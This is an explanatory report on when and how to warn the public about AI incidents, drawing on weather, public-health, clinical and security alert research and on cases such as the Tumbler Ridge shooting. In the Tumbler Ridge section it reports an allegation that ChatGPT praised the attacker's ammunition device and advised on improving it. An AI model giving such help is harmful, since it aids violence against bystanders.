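The immediate triggers are the most useful part for warnings because they don't require anyone to have been hurt. Gomez and colleagues justify them with three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm it leads to. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even one case of smallpox. Under the cost-loss rule, *L* is so large in these cases that a modest probability is enough to justify a warning.

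Many AI harms build up from small events, so a good trigger for warnings has to add them together. At the peak, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Any one of those images might have seemed too minor to escalate. Similarly, a bank that hears of one scam call using a cloned voice has little to announce, but 200 in a week, all imitating its own fraud department, are good reason to warn its customers.

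A few AI harms occur continuously. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If any such harm triggered a warning, the warning would always be on, and people would soon learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. That requires a reliable baseline, which nobody has yet for most AI harms.

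*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* takes a longer-term approach, based on how health agencies track epidemics. It divides the life of a type of incident into six phases and links them to policies such as audits and mandatory reporting. The last column below extends this approach to notices.

| Phase | What is happening | Suitable notice |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has observed an incident | None, but keep looking |
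| Rare occurrence | A few scattered incidents | Individual notification |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use | Public warning |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents are steady and frequent | Standing advice, with warnings about new variants |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue but are fewer and milder | Standing advice |
| Rare, mitigated | Controls work and incidents are uncommon | Individual notification |

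It is hard to tell which phase an incident type is in. A rise in reports may mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become interested. For self-driving cars, the researchers could divide incidents by the miles driven in California. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a very rough guide. Reports also arrive late, after an average of 170 days for self-driving cars. The researchers concluded that statistical models alone could not determine the phase and that panels of experts should decide, with help from the models.

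Phases are therefore no use for warning people about an assistant that someone hijacked this morning. They suit emerging misuse, where someone must decide whether a type of fraud has become common enough to warn a whole country about. People clearly want someone to make such judgements. Four days after an informal blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

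Gomez and colleagues observe that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it does harm, and that they have the least incentive to report it. This is a good argument for mandatory reporting, but developers can't see everything. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns among the ten incidents, and the authors think that even pooling every developer's data would not have revealed the pattern. When fraudsters run voice-cloning software on their own computers, developers may see nothing. The victims will notice first, followed by their banks and the police, so whoever issues warnings needs to hear from them as well.

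### Watches and warnings

American forecasters have an option between silence and a full alarm. They issue a tornado *watch* when conditions are right for tornadoes, so that people stay alert and ready. They issue a tornado *warning* when a tornado is imminent or already present, so that people take shelter.

The cost-loss rule shows why a two-step warning can be better than a single one. Suppose an intruder may be about to steal $100 from each user of an assistant. Turning off its payment feature costs each user $1 in inconvenience and would prevent $60 of the loss. Disconnecting the assistant costs $10 and would prevent all of it. Turning off payments is worthwhile once the probability of an attack passes 1/60, or 1.7%. Disconnecting costs $9 more and saves $40 more, so it becomes the better choice only above 9/40, or 22.5%. Between those probabilities, the provider should issue a watch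 and ask users to turn off payments.

A flagged signal in the earlier example had a 15% chance of being real, which falls in that range. The provider could send a watch immediately, check the logs over the next few hours, and then upgrade the watch to a warning or cancel it. If the signal proves harmless, users lose $1 worth of convenience instead of $10.

With more warning levels, people must learn what each one means and will receive more messages, which may wear them out even when the messages are true. Two levels are probably enough to begin with. A watch should name a precaution, because "be vigilant" gives the user of an AI assistant almost nothing to do.

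### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. Police said about 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

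OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of the company, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that an automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had then considered referring it to the police. They decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

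This was a missed event, but whether OpenAI made the wrong decision is disputed. Families of the victims, survivors and the government of British Columbia are suing the company. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, has written to the town that he is "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the same account today, and that it has made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed and had received no answer when it published its report.

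The test OpenAI used in 2025 was based on how likely and how close an attack was, but not on how many people it might kill. Under the cost-loss rule, a fairly small probability of a school shooting would justify calling the police, as long as the call could do some good. It is hard to judge whether a call would have helped here. According to Israel National News, local police already knew the attacker, had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A referral might have told them little they didn't already suspect. But OpenAI knew about the violent conversations and the police knew about the guns, and someone who knew both would have had more reason to worry than either did.

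False alarms also do harm here. If, for illustration, one in 1,000 referred users would otherwise kill someone and the police stopped half of those attacks, they would investigate 2,000 people for each attack they prevented. Some of those people would be writing crime novels, and some would be in a mental health crisis that a visit from armed officers could make worse. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, wants AI companies to be more open about their practices rather than report more users.

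Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell what its looser referral criteria have achieved. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no other figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). To judge the criteria, outsiders would need to know how many accounts OpenAI flagged, how many referrals led the police to a real danger, and how many attackers it had flagged but not referred. The company plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

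Even the strongest critics of OpenAI's decision would probably not have wanted a *public* warning in June 2025. Announcing that a named teenager had described shootings to a chatbot would have done her grave and possibly permanent harm based on a weak signal, and her neighbours could have done little except avoid her. A private call to the police would have done much less harm and so needed less certainty. It would have served as a kind of watch, leaving the police to decide whether the school needed a warning.

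The case was one of the ten incidents Gomez and colleagues included, and it came out as "discard" because they treated the chatbot as a possible means of detecting the attack, not as one of its causes. That may turn out to be wrong. Mother Jones reported this autumn that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device the attacker made and advised her on improving it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). In any case, the decision to warn shouldn't depend on causation, because people in danger need a warning whether an AI system is causing the danger or has only picked up signs of it.

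On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had tried to keep the logs sealed. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that in September British Columbia's then attorney general said the company had refused to share them with her government. The logs should help outsiders judge how alarming the conversations looked to reviewers in June 2025, before the shooting, although anyone reading them now will know what happened.

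## Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a fall in attention or response caused by the number of alerts, whether true or false, so even a sender who never raised a false alarm could cause it. It is easily confused with the cry-wolf effect, which comes only from false alarms. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea*, for example, attributes "warning fatigue" to frequent false alarms. A provider whose users have stopped listening needs to know which problem it has. It should check its facts more carefully before sending if the problem is false alarms, but if the problem is volume, people would still ignore accurate alerts.

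### Why people stop responding

Alert fatigue can result from habituation or overload. Habituation is the brain's weakening response to a repeated stimulus, such as a ticking clock or a warning. It is involuntary and partly wears off after a rest. Overload occurs when people get so many alerts at once that they can't pick out the ones that matter. Switching alerts off is a deliberate choice, and it blocks every later message, including urgent ones.

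| Reason for not responding | Cause | How researchers can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Cry-wolf effect | Earlier warnings were wrong | Response falls more where false alarms are common |
| Habituation | The same stimulus keeps coming back | Response recovers after a rest or a change of appearance |
| Overload | Too many alerts compete for attention | Response falls with the number that arrive together |
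| Switching off | The recipient has had enough, for whatever reason | Messages no longer get through |

Suppose a provider sends a user 30 warnings in a month, each about a separate, real attempt to break into their email assistant. Each time, the user has to spend ten minutes securing the account, and by the third week they have stopped doing it. The cry-wolf effect can't explain this, because there were no false alarms. The cause may be habituation or overload, but the user may also have read every message and decided that a tenth interruption is more of a burden than the first, which is a rise in *C* under the cost-loss rule. A falling response therefore doesn't by itself show that users have stopped paying attention.

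### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The best evidence that the number of alerts matters separately from their accuracy comes from Ukraine. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the Ukrainian government coordinated the development of a phone app that works like an air-raid siren. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location signals from 17 million devices, about 60% of the country's connected population, to compare movement minute by minute before and after more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022. Movement rose sharply just after an alert but not before it, which is consistent with people running for shelter.

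By the summer the response was much weaker. People finding shelter closer to home doesn't seem to explain the decline, because their phones would still have dropped in altitude as they went down to the basement. Phones did this in March and April, but hardly at all later. The decline also doesn't seem to be due to people staying indoors behind two walls, as the government advised, because the response fell almost identically among people whose phones were away from home or already moving.

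To test whether people had learned to distrust the alerts, the researchers compared places with many recent false alarms to places with few. The response fell about as much in both. But it fell more in places that had spent more of the previous three weeks under alert, a difference that had not existed in the spring.

This is close to evidence that accurate alerts can cause fatigue, but the places with fewer false alarms still had some. An alert can also be correct for a region even if nearly everyone in it notices nothing, because a missile may hit only one street. Many people may have counted such alerts as false. Van Dijcke and colleagues treat growing used to danger as another name for the same explanation. Phone data also can't distinguish someone who slept through the alert from someone who heard it and chose to stay in bed.

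Even so, the researchers estimate that the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35% to 45% of the casualties recorded. If people had kept responding as they did at first, a further 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties could have been avoided. Both estimates rely on the link between movement and casualties in the early months.

The response to ordinary alerts was nearly twice as large on days when the government also sent a special nationwide alert about Russian operations. Telling people why a particular day is different may get them to pay attention again, though the danger may also have been more obvious on those days.

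People can respond less to a later warning because they have already acted on an earlier one, rather than because of alert fatigue. The Living Library summarises a study of evacuation texts in which phone connectivity fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first alerts, while later messages had less and less effect. Many people may have already left by the time those later messages arrived. Similarly, if most users disconnect a hijacked assistant after the first warning, the second will seem to have failed because few users still need to act.

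### Reminders in the clinic

Doctors get alerts all day, and their software records how they respond. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. They received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug warnings.

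One study tested whether alerts overload clinicians or lose their effect over time. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. New reminders generally didn't lose their effect over time. Of the six that the study could follow, only one peaked early and then declined, and it was for flu vaccination, which fewer patients need late in the season.

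Six reminders are not many. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Some apparent overload may also be sensible triage, since a doctor with five reminders and ten minutes might well act on the most important one and leave the rest.

The finding about repeated reminders is the most useful for AI warnings. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed its repeats 88% of the time. A repeated reminder can be accurate, because the patient still hasn't had the vaccine, but give the doctor no new information. Repetition does help in disasters, but there the second message often comes from another source or adds news. A provider that resends an identical warning to users who ignored it should expect it to have little effect.

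Clinicians also remember messages less well when they receive more of them. For *Public health communications and alert fatigue* (2013), Baseman, Revere and colleagues sent messages about real public health events to clinicians in King County, Washington, and telephoned them five to ten days later. With each additional message a week from the local health department, the odds of recalling the content fell by 41%. The researchers didn't control how many messages the department sent, and they measured whether clinicians remembered the messages, not whether they acted on them. Of those who remembered the real topic only after prompting, 28% also said they remembered one the interviewers had made up.

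One hospital staff member interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they had read an alert properly the first time and afterwards just knew it wasn't relevant. Another compared the work to "whack-a-mole".

### Security warnings

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) observed habituation in the brain. Fifteen people in a scanner viewed each of 40 computer-security warnings four times a day for five consecutive days. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell with each repetition and recovered only partly overnight. It fell less when the warnings' appearance changed each time, for example with a red background or a wobble.

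The team then had 102 students spend three weeks installing apps on their own phones from a store the researchers had built. Before each installation, a screen listed what the app wanted to do, and the students had strict instructions to refuse any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos. They saw fewer than five of these screens a day. Among students who always saw the same design, the refusal rate for dangerous apps fell from 87% to 55% over the three weeks. Among students who saw a changing design, it fell from 87% to 76%.

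The warnings were accurate in the sense that the dangerous permissions were forbidden. But nearly two-thirds of the screens listed nothing dangerous, so the students had plenty of practice tapping "accept". The apps were also safe, which meant that ignoring a warning did no harm.

People can see a type of warning for years and still mostly heed it. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* examined more than 25 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. The exception was Chrome's warning about insecure connections, which users clicked through 70.2% of the time, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013). Akhawe and Felt thought either that users were ignoring valid warnings or that the browser was annoying them with invalid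 ones. The data are old, and browsers have changed since.

People can also become used to a warning they have never seen if it looks like notices they routinely dismiss. In *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), 600 paid participants sorted pictures into cartoons and photographs. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, others only after dismissing 14 routine notices about their score. When the warning closely resembled those notices, the share who clicked through it rose from about 25% to 46%. There was no such rise when the warning looked clearly different. To rule out tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they reacted no faster after 14 notices than after none.

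That task lasted five minutes and had an unusual number of pop-ups. A later paper of the same name, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports the same carry-over in three more experiments, two of them in the field. The carry-over was smaller when warnings looked different or required a different response. If an AI assistant announces new features and security emergencies in the same box, users will have learned to close the box before the first emergency appears in it.

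### Switching alerts off

In the year to September 2019, the health provider Kaiser Permanente Colorado sent automated texts or calls to 428,242 adult members. Steiner, Zeng and colleagues (2021) found in *Factors Associated With Opting Out of Automated Text and Telephone Messages* that 2.5% of those who received texts opted out. Compared with people who got fewer than two texts a year, those who got 20 or more had 3.6 times the odds of opting out, while those who got between two and ten had slightly lower odds. A modest number of messages therefore seems to do no harm.

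The effect of sending many messages is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers divided the number of messages each person who opted out had received by the part of the year that had passed. Someone who received two texts in the first month and then opted out counts as receiving 24 a year.

The opt-out rate also depended heavily on the kind of message. Appointment reminders led to about two opt-outs per 1,000 texts, while three mass campaigns with general information, such as where to seek care over the holidays, led to 19 per 1,000. These campaigns made up 5.6% of the texts but caused 27% of the opt-outs. Because opting out applied to all texts, members who opted out after a holiday notice also stopped getting appointment reminders.

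Emergency alerts on phones carry the same risk. In the first decade of the Wireless Emergency Alerts system, American authorities sent more than 84,000 of these text-like warnings to phones in affected areas. According to Nautilus, Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, worries that someone who gets too many alerts about missing people will turn them off and then miss one about a deadly tornado. Each agency sets its own threshold for sending alerts, but too many from one agency can wear out people's patience with alerts from all of them.

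In January 2025, during wildfires, officials mistakenly sent an evacuation alert across Los Angeles County, home to about ten million people. For most of them it was a false alarm. Anyone who turned off their alerts in response did so because of the cry-wolf effect rather than fatigue, but they would be just as unreachable in the next fire.

Professionals also switch off alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that looked at alerts, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately disabled alarms after finding that they exhausted the nurses.

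### How many AI warnings there might be

The 9,001 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues gathered, which go back to January 2016, average about 840 a year. That gives a rough idea of how many warnings one person might receive:

messages per person per year = *N* × *s* × *a* ÷ (1 − *F*)

Here *N* is the number of incidents a year, *s* is the share serious enough for a warning, *a* is the share of warnings that go to a typical person, and *F* is the false alarm ratio. If *F* is 75%, about the figure for American tornado warnings, there are four warnings for every real event.

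A strict threshold might require a risk of death, serious injury or heavy financial loss, and a loose one any harm that recipients could reduce. Suppose 1% of incidents pass the strict threshold and 10% pass the loose one. (Both shares are guesses.)

| Messages per person per year | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives every warning | 34 | 336 |
| Each person receives 5% of warnings | 2 | 17 |

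The Vance team cite an analysis in which Android users received nearly 26 notifications a day, or about 9,500 a year. Even 336 warnings would add less than 4% to that. The bigger worry is that people would mistake the warnings for ordinary notifications. But people may tolerate fewer messages from one sender than from their phone as a whole. At Kaiser Permanente, people were more likely to opt out of texts when they received more than ten a year, and much more likely above 20. By that measure, sending everyone every warning would be too much even under the strict threshold, but sending people only the warnings that concern them would be tolerable under either threshold.

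The estimate could be far off. Many recorded incidents were over before anyone could have acted, which would lower the number of useful warnings. But there are surely more incidents a year now than the ten-year average, and several organisations may send warnings about the same one. If the current rate is three times the average, and a user hears about each incident from the provider, their employer and their bank, the figures are nine times as high. Two carefully targeted messages a year become about 15. The three organisations could avoid much of that by agreeing which of them sends the warning.

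### Remedies and what they cost

**Varied appearance** has the best experimental support, since it made a difference of 21 percentage points after three weeks in the app-store test. But the students saw several warnings a day, whereas most people would see an AI warning only a few times a year. For warnings that rare, looking different from ordinary notifications is probably more important than looking different from each other. Constant changes also make it easier for fraudsters to pass off fakes, because users who have never seen the same warning twice can't recognise a genuine one.

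Separating channels by urgency would reserve the loud alert for emergencies and send everything else through a quieter channel. The *Fog of Warnings* experiments support this indirectly. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that ranking hospital alerts in tiers has proved feasible in single-site studies. However, a serious warning misfiled as minor may go unread. Every sender also thinks its own message is urgent. If each product team at an AI company can use the loud channel, it will soon be as crowded as the quiet one, so somebody has to be able to refuse them.

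The same review mentions software that learns which alerts each clinician ignores and stops showing them. This seems like a bad idea for public warnings, because the people who habitually ignore them may be the ones who most need the next one.

**Bundling** several notices into one message suits minor matters, such as a repaired flaw that exposed nobody's data. Steiner and colleagues suggest combining a patient's upcoming health needs in one message, though they did not test it. A monthly digest would interrupt people less often, but they might ignore more of the items in a long one, since the New York clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they faced more of them in one visit. A digest is also too slow for urgent warnings, such as one about an exposed API key, because the key's owner could wait weeks for the next issue.

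**User control** lets people stop the messages they don't want and keep the rest. At Kaiser Permanente, opting out of an automated call stopped only calls made for the same purpose, which is a better design than the all-or-nothing rule for texts. An AI provider could let users mute watches and digests but ask separately about warnings of an attack in progress. However, people choose their settings when nothing is wrong and they can't know what they will need. Many never open the settings, so they get the provider's default.

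**Narrower targeting** does the most to reduce the volume in the estimate above, and the Kaiser Permanente campaigns suggest that people dislike messages that have little to do with them. But any list leaves out some people at risk. Suppose 10,000 of a provider's million customers are at risk. If the provider always writes to everyone, perhaps 40% of those at risk still respond, which protects 4,000 people. If it writes only to people it believes are at risk, perhaps 60% respond. If that list includes 90% of those at risk, 5,400 are protected. On these invented figures, targeting protects more people as long as the list includes more than two-thirds of those at risk (40% divided by 60%).

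But the total doesn't show who is left out. The broad approach gives all 10,000 people a chance to protect themselves, while the narrow one gives 1,000 of them no chance, and those 1,000 are unlikely to be a random sample. They may share a relative's account, have changed their email address, or never have been customers at all, like people whose messages are in someone else's hijacked mailbox. A bank that warned only its customers over 70 about voice-cloning fraud, for example, would miss a 50-year-old whose daughter's voice is all over the internet.

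A provider can reach some of the people its list misses by also publishing the warning where anyone can look it up, and by asking users to pass it on to those they correspond with. A web page adds almost nothing to alert fatigue because it interrupts nobody, but it won't reach people who have no reason to look. When the harm could be severe and the list is poor, it is better to warn widely and accept that some recipients will find the warning a nuisance.

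## Trust that matches the reliability of the source

Trust in a source of warnings is calibrated when it matches the source's reliability. Companies and agencies usually want people to trust them more, but someone who completely trusts an unreliable source will spend a lot of time and money responding to its false alarms.

### A source that is right 30% of the time

Suppose someone receives 20 warnings over several years from a source that is right 30% of the time. Each warning concerns a possible loss of $200, which a protective action would fully prevent. In ten cases the action is changing a password, which takes $5 worth of time. In the other ten it is going without an AI assistant for a week, which costs $100 in lost work. With these invented figures, three people with different attitudes to the source can expect the following costs.

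| | Ten cheap precautions | Ten expensive precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | $50 | $1,000 | $1,050 |
| Never acts | $600 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Acts when the stakes justify it | $50 | $600 | $650 |

By the cost-loss rule, changing the password is worthwhile if the chance of a loss is above 2.5%, and giving up the assistant is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%. If the chance is 30%, it makes sense to change the password and keep the assistant.

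People's trust in the source only has to be roughly right, because any estimate between 2.5% and 50% of how often it is right leads to the same decisions as knowing the exact figure. Someone who thinks the source is right 60% of the time will act on every warning and pay $400 more than necessary, while someone who thinks it is right 2% of the time will ignore every warning and pay $550 more than necessary.

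Being reliable is different from being honest. A provider with poor monitoring may issue many false alarms while openly admitting that most of its warnings turn out to be wrong. Such a provider needs better detection. If a provider has excellent logs but hides what it finds in them, someone outside the company needs to check what it says.

### What raises and lowers trust

People trust a source less when they think it makes mistakes. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a large regional survey about tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service. Respondents who thought the warnings were less accurate trusted the service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning.

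The researchers also matched the survey answers to the service's archive of warnings and tornadoes. People's views of the service's accuracy partly reflected what had happened where they lived, but also their knowledge and demographic characteristics. This is a little more encouraging than Trainor and colleagues' finding that residents had hardly any idea of their local false alarm ratio. Still, trust that depends only partly on a source's record can be poorly calibrated.

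An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), shows one way this trust can go wrong. The 354 participants, all psychology students, each ran an imaginary company that kept roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. Some participants received advice from a computer, which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing passed a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the participant.

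Participants trusted the advice least when the threshold was 10%, which produced the most false alarms. They rated their trust at 2.3 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.6 at the 20% threshold and about 2.8 at 40%. But 20% was the best threshold. Someone who always followed the advice would have finished with $15,000 at 20% but nothing at 40%, because the computer gave no warning before so many freezes. The differences in trust were small, but they suggest that people notice a source's false alarms more readily than its missed events. An AI company could therefore gain trust it doesn't deserve by warning only when it is nearly certain.

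Showing participants the probability of freezing alongside the advice raised their average trust from 2.5 to 2.7. According to Insurance Journal, it also improved their decisions and compliance with the advice more than reducing false alarms did.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found something similar in a 100-round game in which some players could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. When paying was the better choice, players who saw the probability of a loss paid 88% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only a recommendation and 82% for those who saw both. False alarms reduced compliance in all three groups, but most among players who saw only recommendations. Bolton and Katok think that a recommendation without a probability conveys false certainty and so loses more credibility when it proves wrong. In a second study, they told players how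 the recommendation had been worked out, but this was no substitute for showing the probability.

Stating the probability helps because some warnings from the same source are more likely to be right than others. In the earlier example, the average of 30% might come from two warnings with a 90% chance of being right and eight with a 15% chance. Someone who knew each warning's probability would give up the assistant for the first two and ignore the other eight, which would cut the expected cost of all ten from $600 to $440.

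These experiments gave people dozens of warnings and told them what happened after each one. Users of an AI assistant may get two warnings a year and never learn whether either was right, so their trust will depend more on first impressions and on what the provider tells them afterwards. In an earlier version of the road-salting task, participants who started with a run of poor forecasts gave later, better ones an average trust rating of 2.4 out of 5. The average was 2.9 among participants who saw the better forecasts first.

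### Admitting uncertainty

Companies may worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 people on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

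| | Average trust in the number | Average trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Figure and range | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Figure and verbal statement | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust in the number or in its source, while the verbal statement lowered both. Across all four experiments, the range did slightly lower trust in the number (by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal statement) but had practically no effect on trust in the source. This is roughly how calibrated trust would work, because people should rely a little less on an uncertain number but have no reason to think worse of a source for admitting the uncertainty.

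The way a source expresses uncertainty affects how much readers trust a number. In the third experiment, a range next to a central figure didn't lower trust in the number, but a range on its own did, and so did a "±" after the figure. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. A company that writes "an estimated 5,000 accounts" therefore conveys little of its uncertainty to readers.

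The BBC experiment used a real article from October 2019. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The second group noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. But these readers already thought well of the statisticians, and a company in the middle of a scandal can't count on the same goodwill. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but didn't affect trust in the source.

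Average reactions to numerical ranges can hide the people who react badly. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites earlier studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

None of these studies asked people to do anything about a danger, but they did concern uncertainty about present facts, which companies often face just after an AI incident. For example, a company may know that an intruder opened between 3,000 and 8,000 mailboxes. The evidence favours giving its best estimate with that range, rather than a vague phrase such as "a number of users may have been affected".

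### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

Hawaii's false missile alert went out to phones and broadcasters across the state at 8.07 am on 13 January 2018 and ended with the words "This is not a drill". An employee of the state's emergency management agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack.

According to a timeline from MPR News (2018), the agency had told the governor, David Ige, by 8.09 that the alert was false. It told the public on Twitter and Facebook at 8.20. Ige didn't share that message until 8.24, and later said he hadn't known his Twitter password. The correction reached phones at 8.45. So for at least 36 of the 38 minutes, officials knew there was no missile while many people who had received the alert did not.

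*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's exercise plans had no process for sending an all-clear, and that its missile checklist didn't include contacting the official who dealt with the public. The Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

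The mistake's effect on trust is harder to judge. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress on behalf of the same regulator that the alert had caused "widespread panic" and damaged the credibility of alerts. The research gives little support for the claim of panic. *Don't panic* (University of Georgia) summarises a survey by Sarah DeYoung and colleagues, in which most respondents didn't seek shelter immediately but looked for more information and checked what others were doing.

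Some evidence supports the second claim. Murthy and colleagues sorted 14,530 original tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction and the 38 minutes after it into themes. Mistrust of the authorities became a theme only in the second period, as expected, since most people had only just learned of the mistake. The themes show that some people were mistrustful, but not how many. UC Irvine describes a larger study of 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people in Hawaii, covering the six weeks before the alert and the 18 days after it. Many people remained frightened after the correction, but people can stay frightened and still trust the next alert.

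In DeYoung's survey, some respondents said they no longer trusted their local government to handle emergencies, and respondents were more likely to trust future tsunami warnings than future missile warnings. The loss of trust may therefore have been mostly limited to the kind of warning that had failed. But the respondents were volunteers recruited through social media and email. They also weren't surveyed before the false alert, so Hawaiians may always have found tsunami warnings more believable.

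An AI provider could make the same mistake as the Hawaiian agency. Suppose it wrongly tells 40,000 users that an intruder controls their assistant. An engineer notices the error within two minutes, but nobody has written a correction or knows who may send one. Users will keep disconnecting the assistant and cancelling payments until they hear otherwise, and a social media post will reach only some of them. The provider should write the correction in advance and let whoever is on duty send it to everyone who received the warning.

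### Companies, governments and independent investigators

The developer usually knows the most about an AI incident but also has the most to lose from an alarming account of it. OpenAI's mistaken reassurance about credentials in the Medicare case may equally have come from haste or self-interest. Readers can't easily tell which from outside, so they have reason to be cautious about such reassurances either way.

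A short calculation shows how much a reassurance should count. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an intruder copied customers' data. If the data are safe, the company says it has found "no evidence" of copying 95% of the time. If the data are gone, it still says so 60% of the time, because its logs are incomplete or its lawyers are cautious. After hearing the reassurance, a customer should lower the probability only from 20% to about 14%. If an independent investigator with full access would miss the copying only 10% of the time, the same words from that investigator should lower it to about 3%. (These rates are invented too.)

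Developers can also gain from making an incident sound impressive, because some customers and investors will be interested in a model that can break into a government server. A company might therefore exaggerate what its model can do and play down the harm the model caused, sometimes in the same announcement. Readers can't correct for this by assuming that everything a company says is too optimistic, or that everything it says is too alarming.

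It makes sense to judge each statement by what the company gains from it. A provider loses business when it tells customers to disconnect its product, so they have good reason to believe that warning. A company loses nothing by saying "No customer data was affected", so that statement deserves more scrutiny. A claim that the model showed "unprecedented capability" is probably closer to advertising, and users can't act on it.

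Governments have their own reasons for shaping the news, even though they have no product to sell. In the Medicare case, for example, the vulnerable server was the government's own. Governments also often depend on the developer for the facts, and independent investigators may too. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in needed OpenAI's permission and came out weeks after the danger had passed. Independent investigators are better placed to check earlier warnings than to issue urgent ones.

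AI companies start with little public trust. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that people trust the makers of AI even less than they trust AI itself.

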